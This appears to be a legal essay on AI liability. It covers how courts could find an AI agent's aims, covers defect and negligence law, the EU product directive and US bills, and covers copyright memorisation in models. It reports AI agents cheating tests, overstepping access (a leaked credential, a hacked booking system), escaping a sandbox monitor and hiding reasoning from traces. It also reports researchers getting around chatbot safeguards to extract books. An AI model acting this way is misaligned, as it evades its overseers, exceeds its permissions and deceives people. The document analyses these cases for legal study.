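In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a way to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional actor. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores the system from 0 to 4 on five qualities: purpose (having a stable objective), foresight (anticipating consequences), volition (starting things without a prompt), temporal commitment (persisting despite interruptions) and coherence (choosing steps that fit the goal). The average determines the system's level, also from 0 to 4. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical agent that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0 (level 3), and suggest that a lawyer approve its key clauses.

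They describe the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated, and warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation. Its more basic limitation as trial evidence is that it measures how strongly a system pursues goals, not which goal it was pursuing. The average can also hide the lack of a crucial ability. A system that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0, would average 3.2 and reach level 3. Under Ashton's definitions it could hardly intend any result, because it foresees none. The test is better suited to deciding how much supervision a system needs.

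Mukherjee and Chang use an AI's "operational agency" to trace fault to people. They treat goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, and look for it in the reward function (the rule that scores a system's attempts during training), the objective function of an optimisation program, and the examples used for fine-tuning. In their view, if a developer rewarded a system for circumventing copyright protection, that would be direct evidence of specific intent to infringe. An instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" might instead indicate recklessness or negligence. They use the system's ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for reasonable care.

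Examining the reward function is a sensible way to investigate a developer, because people choose reward functions and leave records of why. It is a less reliable guide to the system's own aim. Developers rewarded one CoinRun agent for getting the coin, but it learned to run to the right. If it had caused damage on the way, it would have been wrong to explain the damage as the result of an attempt to get the coin.

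### Logs of what the agent did

An action log can show which commands an agent ran, in what order and with what access. It can also show repeated or escalating attempts, which are hard to explain as a mistake. In one hacking test at the UK government's AI Security Institute, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

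The institute describes this as an attempt to cheat. The log alone would support a mechanistic description, in which code on an outside server tried to connect to the test system. Before accepting that the model was trying to cheat, a court would want to rule out other explanations, such as that it was trying to diagnose a broken test. The court could check whether the code requested the answer, which would suggest cheating, or an error report, which would not.

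Logs are often too long for people to read, so companies use other models to search them. AISI treats its automated count of cheating attempts as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some. A monitor finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, finds that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped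 undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations. An undetected action may still be in the log, where an investigator who knows what to look for can find it later.

### Runs with one fact changed

Rerunning an incident with a change is probably the best available evidence of an aim, provided that the investigator chooses the right change. Suppose an expert in the heater case finds that the agent denies the overheating reports in 120 of 200 replays with the refund target and in 10 of 200 without it. That would show that the target contributed to the denials, which may be all the customer needs to prove against the manager who set it.

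To test the agent's aim, the expert should keep the target but secure the outcome in advance, by having the customer write that she does not want a refund and only wants to know whether the heater is safe. If the denials fall to about 10 in another 200 runs, the agent was probably denying the reports to avoid a refund. If they stay near 120, it probably had some other reason, perhaps that it had learned to reassure customers. Because the agent's answers vary, a single rerun would prove very little.

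*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a systematic method for assessing intention in autonomous systems that have caused harm. The method generates counterfactual scenarios and calculates an "intention quotient". This requires a mathematical model of the environment, which is feasible for a car approaching a crossing but much harder for an agent with internet access.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted less when their software detected an emissions test. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The model may not have acted differently as a result, but a defendant could still use the figure to challenge an expert's invented scenario, and a claimant could use it if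 the model's behaviour in the reruns looked too innocent.

An expert can partly solve this problem by replaying the original incident instead of inventing a new one. The model has no memory of the first run, so if the expert supplies the same text up to the decisive moment and changes one line, the replay should look almost as real to the model as the original did. This becomes harder once the agent does something new, because someone has to simulate how the website or customer responds.

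### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can look like a confession, as when one of OpenAI's agents described using a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized". The trace shows that the model produced those words before it acted, but doesn't by itself show whether they affected the action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. These models are old, but the method would work on newer ones. The result is a warning against treating a trace as a complete list of reasons.

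Newer models may leave even more out of their reasoning traces. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models it had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their traces when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models omit content without being told to. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

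A trace that describes a harmful plan is therefore stronger evidence than a trace that omits one. Even an incriminating trace needs checking, because a model can write about a plan and then act for other reasons. An expert could delete the passage about the plan, let the model continue from there and see whether it still takes the same action.

The weight of a trace as evidence also depends on how the developer trained the model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for traces that revealed cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but learned to leave it out of its traces. A court should ask whether a developer has trained a model this way before treating a clean trace as favourable evidence.

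### Readings of internal activity

Researchers can also record the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and use other software to translate them into words. This could reveal something the trace omits. For example, it could show that a model represented the overheating reports as true while writing that there were none.

The translation may be wrong, and a pattern that researchers associate with deception might also appear when a model reads a detective story. An expert should therefore be able to state how often the tool gives false alarms and show that suppressing the pattern changes the behaviour. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that such tools were becoming the basis of monitors the company uses in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits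 of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood". For now, a court could reasonably use an internal reading to support other evidence, but should not base a finding of intent on it alone.

### What a court could ask for

None of these tests is possible if the company has deleted the records or retired the model. At the Senate hearing in September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", meaning their reasoning traces, as Roll Call reports. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* likewise counts investigating incidents after they occur as part of oversight. But traces alone would not allow an expert to rerun anything. A fuller list would be:

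| What to preserve | What an expert could do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the weights, and the settings for random choices | Rerun the incident with one fact changed |
| Standing instructions, messages, tool permissions and tool results | Establish what information the agent had, and rebuild its context |
| The raw reasoning trace, not a summary | See what it mentions, then delete passages and rerun |
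| Logs from the systems the agent used | Check the agent's account against records it could not edit |
| Reward functions, fine-tuning examples and instructions to human raters | Find out what the developer rewarded or penalised |
| Earlier tests and incident reports | Establish what the company knew about similar behaviour |

The company does not need to store readings of internal activity, because an expert with the same weights and text can recompute them with only small numerical differences.

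American courts already have most of the powers they need. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information, within limits of relevance and proportionality. The EU's new product liability directive also has disclosure rules. A developer will object to handing over its model's weights, which are valuable and possibly dangerous. A judge could instead have a neutral expert run the tests on the developer's own computers. Each side should submit the changes it wants to test beforehand, and the expert should report every run, so that neither side can select only the results that suit it.

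In the heater case, the prompts, the logs and a few hundred reruns would probably be enough. But the retailer may not have the weights, in which case the customer would also need an order against the developer before the developer withdraws that version of the model.

The main gap in the American rules is that a company's duty to preserve evidence generally begins only when it should expect a lawsuit. If the company loses electronic records after that, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable to it only if the judge finds that it intended to deprive the other side of them. A company that automatically deletes all its AI system's records after 30 days, before anyone complains, has probably broken no rule. A legislature that makes liability depend on an AI's aim should therefore also set a minimum period for keeping these records.

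## Making liability depend on defects and reasonable care

The customer whose heater caught fire can argue that the software was defective or that the retailer ran it carelessly. Neither argument requires proof that the agent wanted anything, so she may not need records of its aims. She also has a simpler claim over the heater itself, so the claim about the agent matters most if the heater's maker has gone bankrupt. The law firm Jones Walker observes that courts can apply existing tort and product-liability rules to harm involving an AI system without first deciding whether it is conscious or a legal person.

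### Three kinds of defect

American law distinguishes defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with a hairline crack does. The maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent. AI models seldom have manufacturing defects, because every copy has the same weights, though a company might install a corrupted file or the wrong version.

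Learned behaviour makes it harder to tell manufacturing defects from design defects. Suppose a developer's written specification forbids false safety statements, but the model makes one in every 10,000 answers. A claimant could argue that the specification is the intended design, so the false answer is a manufacturing defect. The developer would reply that every copy has the same error rate, so any fault lies in the design. The developer probably has the better argument, which makes the claimant's case harder because design defects are harder to prove.

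Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. California allows both, but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) its Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectation test to products that people know well enough to have expectations about. Most people would expect an agent not to deny the existence of fourteen overheating reports it has just retrieved, but they have no such expectation about how often a model should misread a clause in a shipping contract. As chatbots' errors become better known, consumers can expect less safety from them, which makes the consumer-expectation test easier to meet.

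The risk-utility test requires a court to identify the design. People chose the training data, how to score answers, the refund instruction, the agent's tools and the checks on its messages, but nobody chose the individual weights. A claimant will usually do better by criticising one of those choices than the weights.

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. Chatbots usually carry a notice that they make mistakes, and such a notice helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. The notice is much less useful to someone whose heater smells of burning and who has no other way to look up the reports. It would be more useful for the developer to warn the retailer, for example, that strict cost targets make false statements more common.

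### A hypothetical safeguard

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed negligence law's standard of reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm.

In the heater case, the retailer's agent sent 300 false denials in four months, or about 900 a year. Suppose one denial in 2,000 leads to a fire that a truthful answer would have prevented, and an average fire costs $250,000. Suppose also that an automatic check comparing each message with the search results would catch 90 per cent of the false denials and cost $60,000 a year.

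| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| False denials reaching customers each year | 900 | 90 |
| Expected fires | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Expected harm | $112,500 | $11,250 |
| Cost of the check | None | $60,000 |

The check prevents $101,250 of expected harm for $60,000, so leaving it out was careless. Paying people to read all of the agent's messages might cost another $400,000 and prevent at most $11,250 of further expected harm, so the law would not require it.

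The answer depends heavily on how often a denial leads to a fire, which nobody knows. If only one denial in 5,000 did, the check would prevent $40,500 of harm and the retailer could reasonably do without it. The customer would then lose her negligence claim even though the agent had misled her. A few days of testing could at least have revealed how often the agent denied the reports, and a court may count the failure to test against the retailer.

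Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents define how much care developers must take or who pays for damage by rogue agents. But a claimant does not always need to explain the fault in detail. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that if an autonomous car runs a red light, for example, a court could infer fault from the event itself.

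### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain kinds of harm from defective products, no matter how careful the manufacturers were.

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, and the recitals confirm that this covers AI systems. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a retailer that built its own agent could be liable. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

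The recitals also exclude information. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A developer might argue that a false message about a heater is information too. The customer's best answer is that her complaint is about a program that contradicts its own search results, and the message is only how the fault affected her. EU courts will have to decide how far that answer works for chatbots.

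Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. This answers the responsibility gap fairly directly, at least for the harms the directive covers. The clause on learning matters more for a model that the developer keeps retraining on customers' conversations than for one whose weights stay fixed.

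Under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to proportionality and protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, in which case a developer could not comply by handing over only unexplained numbers.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 contains several presumptions:

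- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

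The defendant can rebut any of these. The last matters most for learned behaviour, because an expert may be able to show that a model probably caused the harm without being able to explain how.

Under Article 11, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. It can also plead that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may restrict this defence. The test for this second defence is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own staff's ignorance. If an outside tester could have elicited the false denials with known methods, the defence should fail.

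### An uneven start

From 9 December 2026, member states must apply the directive to products that go on the market after that date. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from the same day. Austria is late in passing its law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that consultation on the Austrian draft closed on 12 November and that the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

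In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the state may have to compensate people for its delay. So a German and an Austrian with the same injury from the same software could have different claims in the first months after the deadline.

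The EU had planned a second directive for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would abandon the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

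*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants an act that also covers testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the product directive gives a defence to a manufacturer that has not put its product on the market or into service, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested.

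### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on its chatbots and that the company had designed them to seem like real people.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed. The main product-liability question was whether the app was a product, since American courts usually refuse to treat ideas as products. In 1991 an appeals court rejected a product claim by mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. Conway let Garcia sue over aspects of the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not over ideas and expressions in the characters' conversations. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats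 the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product liability to AI.

Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which does not bind other judges.

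The distinction between design and expression may be hard to maintain. An age check is clearly a design feature. But a chatbot's tendency to encourage a user to keep talking comes from training choices and exists only in what the chatbot writes. The lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine family's, could force courts to decide whether such a tendency counts as design or expression. In the later ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the court called an AI agent a tool, which is compatible with treating it as a product, but the case concerned computer access and the court did not rule on defects.

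### The AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM Act

Two American proposals would make these questions easier for claimants. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI with a toy car that breaks and injures a child. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

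Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use. A claimant alleging a defective design would have to identify a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. A court could infer a defect from the circumstances, without proof of a specific fault.

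The bill's drafting is flawed because the rule about alternative designs refers to the claim for careless design, while the bill attaches strict liability to the separate claim for a defective condition. A claimant could therefore argue that the strict claim does not require an alternative design, which would make it easier to use than the careless-design claim even though it is harsher. Developers would presumably argue that Congress could not have meant that.

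The bill could also let the retailer in the heater case avoid federal liability, even though it wrote the dangerous instruction. A deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, but a use that the developer intended counts as neither. If the developer sold the agent for handling refunds, the retailer could argue that a refund target was an intended use. If the court agreed, it would have to dismiss the retailer from the federal claim as long as the developer was in the case and could pay. The customer would then need a state negligence claim to sue the retailer.

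Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make suing easier for third parties. The word "misconduct" in the title implies an agent that acts, but if liability does not depend on the developer's care, a court would not need to find that the AI agent misbehaved in any moral sense. The draft is at an earlier stage than the AI LEAD Act, which is already before a Senate committee.

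### Where the system's aims still matter

Under defect law, a claimant doesn't have to prove mental states, but facts about a system's apparent goals can still be evidence. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. A developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen this from a request to book a class. The person who lost the place could call an expert to explain that agents trained to complete tasks sometimes do so in ways nobody wanted.

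That explanation describes the agent as pursuing a goal, but the court would use it to predict behaviour, which is the use Dennett defended. The court would not have to find that this particular agent intended to hack anything. The best evidence would be a rate, such as how often the agent tried to get around an access control when a test blocked its assigned task. A developer that had measured a high rate would have difficulty arguing that the result was unforeseeable.

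Describing an AI system as an agent can also help the defendant. When somebody carelessly leaves a door open and a burglar walks in, a court may treat the burglar's choice as breaking the chain of causation. A developer could compare its agent with the burglar, although California's AB 316 now rules out autonomy as a defence. The comparison is weak outside California too, because the agent's behaviour is what the developer made and sold. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common claim that AI's unpredictability defeats causation.

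Users' beliefs about the system also matter. A customer has more reason to stop worrying about her heater if an agent writes "I have checked our records" than if a web page displays "no matching reports". The company chose to give the software a first-person voice, so the voice's effect on trust is part of the product's presentation under Article 7 and part of the foreseeable risk under American law. A court can consider that people treat a chatbot as a friend without deciding whether the chatbot is capable of friendship.

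### Blame, lost money and safer designs

One objection to defect law is that it does not distinguish between degrees of blame. A retailer that tested its agent thoroughly and missed a rare error could owe the customer the same compensation as one that noticed the false denials and let them continue because refunds were falling. Punitive damages or a prosecution can reflect the difference, but both generally require evidence of what people knew or wanted. It seems acceptable to use defect law to compensate the customer and leave condemning the company to these other measures.

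The limits on what she can recover are more serious. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that under the EU directive, a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It contrasts the customers of JPMorgan, who must bear the losses their AI agents cause. Here is how the directive would treat some losses from AI systems, assuming that the system was on the market and defective:

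| What happens | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent hides reports that a heater overheats | Burnt curtains | Yes, unless a court treats the message as mere information |
| The same agent refuses a valid refund | The price of the heater | No |
| An agent sets up a pyramid scheme | Investors' savings | No |
| An agent breaks into a company's servers | The cost of investigating | No, because only natural persons can claim |
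| A chatbot makes a teenager's depression worse | Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |

American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses, and negligence law often does too. The investors in the pyramid scheme would probably have to sue for fraud, which again raises questions about knowledge and intent. The mechanistic route is therefore weakest for the losses that office agents are most likely to cause.

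Identifying a safer design can also be hard. An expert may suspect that different training would have prevented the false denials, but proving it could mean retraining a large model at enormous cost, and the new model might make other errors. Evidence about safeguards outside the model's weights is much cheaper to gather. An expert can add the automatic check, replay 200 complaints, and count both the false denials it catches and the correct messages it blocks. The expert can also compare the model with an earlier version or a competitor's model.

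This approach works only if the alternative is close enough to the original product. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicine is safer in one sense, but it is a different and less useful product. Changes to a system after launch are also a problem, because American design claims usually depend on what the product was like when the company sold it. The claimant must prove which version gave the harmful answer, and the company may have updated the system several times since.

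### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks requiring proof of carelessness lets AI developers impose too much risk on others. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the argument, identifies two main problems with current American law: claimants must prove negligence, and punitive damages are too limited. Weil would apply strict liability and make punitive damages easier to obtain.

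The argument for strict liability is strongest when nobody knows how to make a system safe. If no known precaution would have prevented the harm, a negligence claim fails. Strict liability still makes the developer pay for harm the system causes, so the developer has a reason to invent a better precaution or delay the release.

Punitive damages address disasters so large that the developer could never pay for them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay $100 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million of it. Weil would make up the difference in cases where something similar but smaller goes wrong. If there is a 2 per cent chance of such a near miss each year, the punitive damages for one would have to be

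($1 billion − $0.1 billion) / 0.02 = $45 billion

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Whether harm to the participants counts as a near miss depends on why it happened. An accident caused by misreading a dosage table is little evidence of larger dangers, but if the system deceived people to get them into the trial, a more capable system might do something far worse. Weil's proposal starts from strict liability, which requires no finding about the system's aim, but setting the punitive damages could require one.

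The size of the award would also depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so an award of $45 billion for a small accident would face a challenge. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil argues in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, that this requirement fits poorly with deterrence and that state courts could change it. If they did, an award of punitive damages would no longer show that a company had behaved badly.

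In a blog post for LawAI, Weil also acknowledges that liability works badly for disasters that occur without smaller incidents as warnings, and that it cannot make one laboratory pay for inducing its rivals to race. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses compulsory liability insurance, which would require legislation.

The main reply to Weil is that strict liability would discourage useful systems. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents a hundred deaths a year and causes five. Its developer would have to pay for the five but might earn very little from the hundred, and could decide to withdraw the chatbot. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. The RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would go further and give developers conditional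 immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors use their products, though not for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

The medical chatbot example is a good reason to subsidise useful systems or limit damages, but a weaker reason to leave the five families without compensation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* compares advocates of AI liability with earlier tort reformers, but concedes that the advocates have a point and asks whether users with little technical expertise should bear all the risks. The case for strict liability is even stronger for bystanders. A patient can at least roughly weigh the chatbot's benefits against its risks, and may pay less in return for accepting those risks, whereas the person who lost a place in the fitness class had no dealings with the agent.

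## Deciding whether a model contains a copyrighted work

A company that copies a novel without permission generally infringes the copyright even if it believed it had a licence, because copyright law seldom requires proof of intent. The novelist must still show that the company made a copy, and with an AI model it can be hard to establish where that copy is. The files of training text are ordinary copies, and so is an answer that repeats a chapter. The weights are harder to classify because engineers cannot identify which numbers hold the chapter.

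Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that liability depends largely on whether a model's weights count as a copy of the work. If they do, the developer infringed by creating the model, unless a defence such as fair use applies. Anyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even if nobody ever asks it for the work. If the weights contain only information that a program can use to assemble the text on request, the output may infringe, but the model itself probably doesn't. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients by July 2026.

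### Measuring memorisation

Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce specific training material. It is verbatim if the output matches the material exactly, and near-verbatim if the differences are small, such as a changed comma or spelling. Because nobody can read a passage directly from the weights, researchers test for memorisation using extraction, which means giving the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the rest.

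Many early studies tried to extract each passage only once. But a chatbot's answers vary, so a passage that doesn't appear on the first attempt may appear on the fiftieth. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a measure based on a number of attempts, n, and a probability, p. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given its beginning, has at least probability p of producing the exact continuation at least once in n independent attempts.

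Say that one attempt succeeds with probability q. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the measure requires

1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p

Solving for n gives the formula in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026):

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

To find q, an expert multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn. For a passage of 50 tokens, or roughly 40 English words, small differences in those probabilities have a large effect:

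| Probability of each correct token | Chance of success per attempt (q) | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 1 in 1,100 trillion | About 780 trillion | About 5,200 trillion |
| 0.9 | 0.5 per cent | 135 | 892 |
| 0.99 | 60 per cent | 1 | 5 |

An average probability of 0.5 per token would already be high for prose the model had never seen, so a passage that appears once in a few hundred attempts almost certainly did not appear by luck. Lemley and Cooper regard even one success in 1,000 attempts with the same prompt as strong evidence of memorisation, if the experiment is sound. A defendant's lawyer who tells a judge that the model "almost never" produces the passage may be right about what ordinary users see, but the model's weights may still contain it.

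The result also depends on how the program chooses tokens. If every correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, a program that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities will reproduce the passage in 0.5 per cent of attempts. With the same weights, a program that always picks the most probable token will reproduce it every time. But suppose 49 of the correct tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other has a probability of 0.45, while a wrong token at that point has 0.50. Random drawing then reproduces the passage about 27 per cent of the time, while always picking the most probable token never does. Hayes and colleagues warn that developers who test only with the most probable token may report much less extraction than users could see.

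An expert who has the weights can calculate q without generating any text, but an expert who has only a chatbot account must make the attempts and count the successes. The second expert should also turn off web search, because if the chatbot finds a song's lyrics online and repeats them, its output is not evidence that the weights contain them.

Exact matching is too strict a test for copyright, since changing a few commas does not avoid infringement. Hayes and colleagues also proposed a version of their measure that tolerates a set amount of difference. A court using it would have to decide how much difference to allow, which is both a legal and a technical question.

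### Two novels in one model

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. Across more than 3,000 experiments, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it produced nearly all of the book's 304 pages from a short snippet of the opening. The output matched the book by 99.2 per cent on simple measures of similarity. Most of the differences were in formatting, or between American spellings in the output and British ones in the researchers' reference copy. The first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* produced hundreds of pages of that novel.

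The researchers tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The model wrote a plausible imitation that soon departed from the book. It named the hero, James Stark, though the prompt had not mentioned him. The model had therefore retained something about the novel, but copyright does not normally protect a character's name on its own.

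Such differences arise partly because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, and people quote Harry Potter all over the internet. Memorisation also varies between versions and sizes of the same model. A claimant therefore needs evidence about her own book and the particular model she is suing over.

A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different prompt or method might have worked. Later experiments by Cooper, Lemley and others found that many apparent failures were near-verbatim copies, which tests for exact matches had not counted. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues also obtained copyrighted books from commercial products. They had to get around safeguards on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. All four models are now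 old, but they illustrate why a filter on a chatbot's answers is poor evidence of what its weights contain.

Average memorisation rates are of little use in a dispute over one book. Lemley and Cooper report estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences, but these depend heavily on the experiment. Another study put a model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, based on small models trained under special conditions. A lawyer could multiply that figure by Llama's 70 billion parameters and tell a jury that the model has room for about 31 gigabytes, or tens of thousands of novels, but this would not establish which books it has memorised.

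### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI's models had produced the lyrics with few changes in response to simple requests. The parties agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. OpenAI argued that its models did not store or copy particular texts, and that their parameters reflected what the models had learned from the training data as a whole.

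On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on most points. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of the model. It compared the outputs with the originals and decided that the texts were too long and complex to match by coincidence. It also held that the answers were infringing copies and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for them.

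The court relied mainly on Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which covers direct or indirect reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". It held that this covered the lyrics even though they existed in the model only as probabilities, because someone could perceive them with the help of a technical device, as with a song on a disc. The court accepted that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, could cover the assembly of training data, but not the memorisation of whole lyrics in the model.

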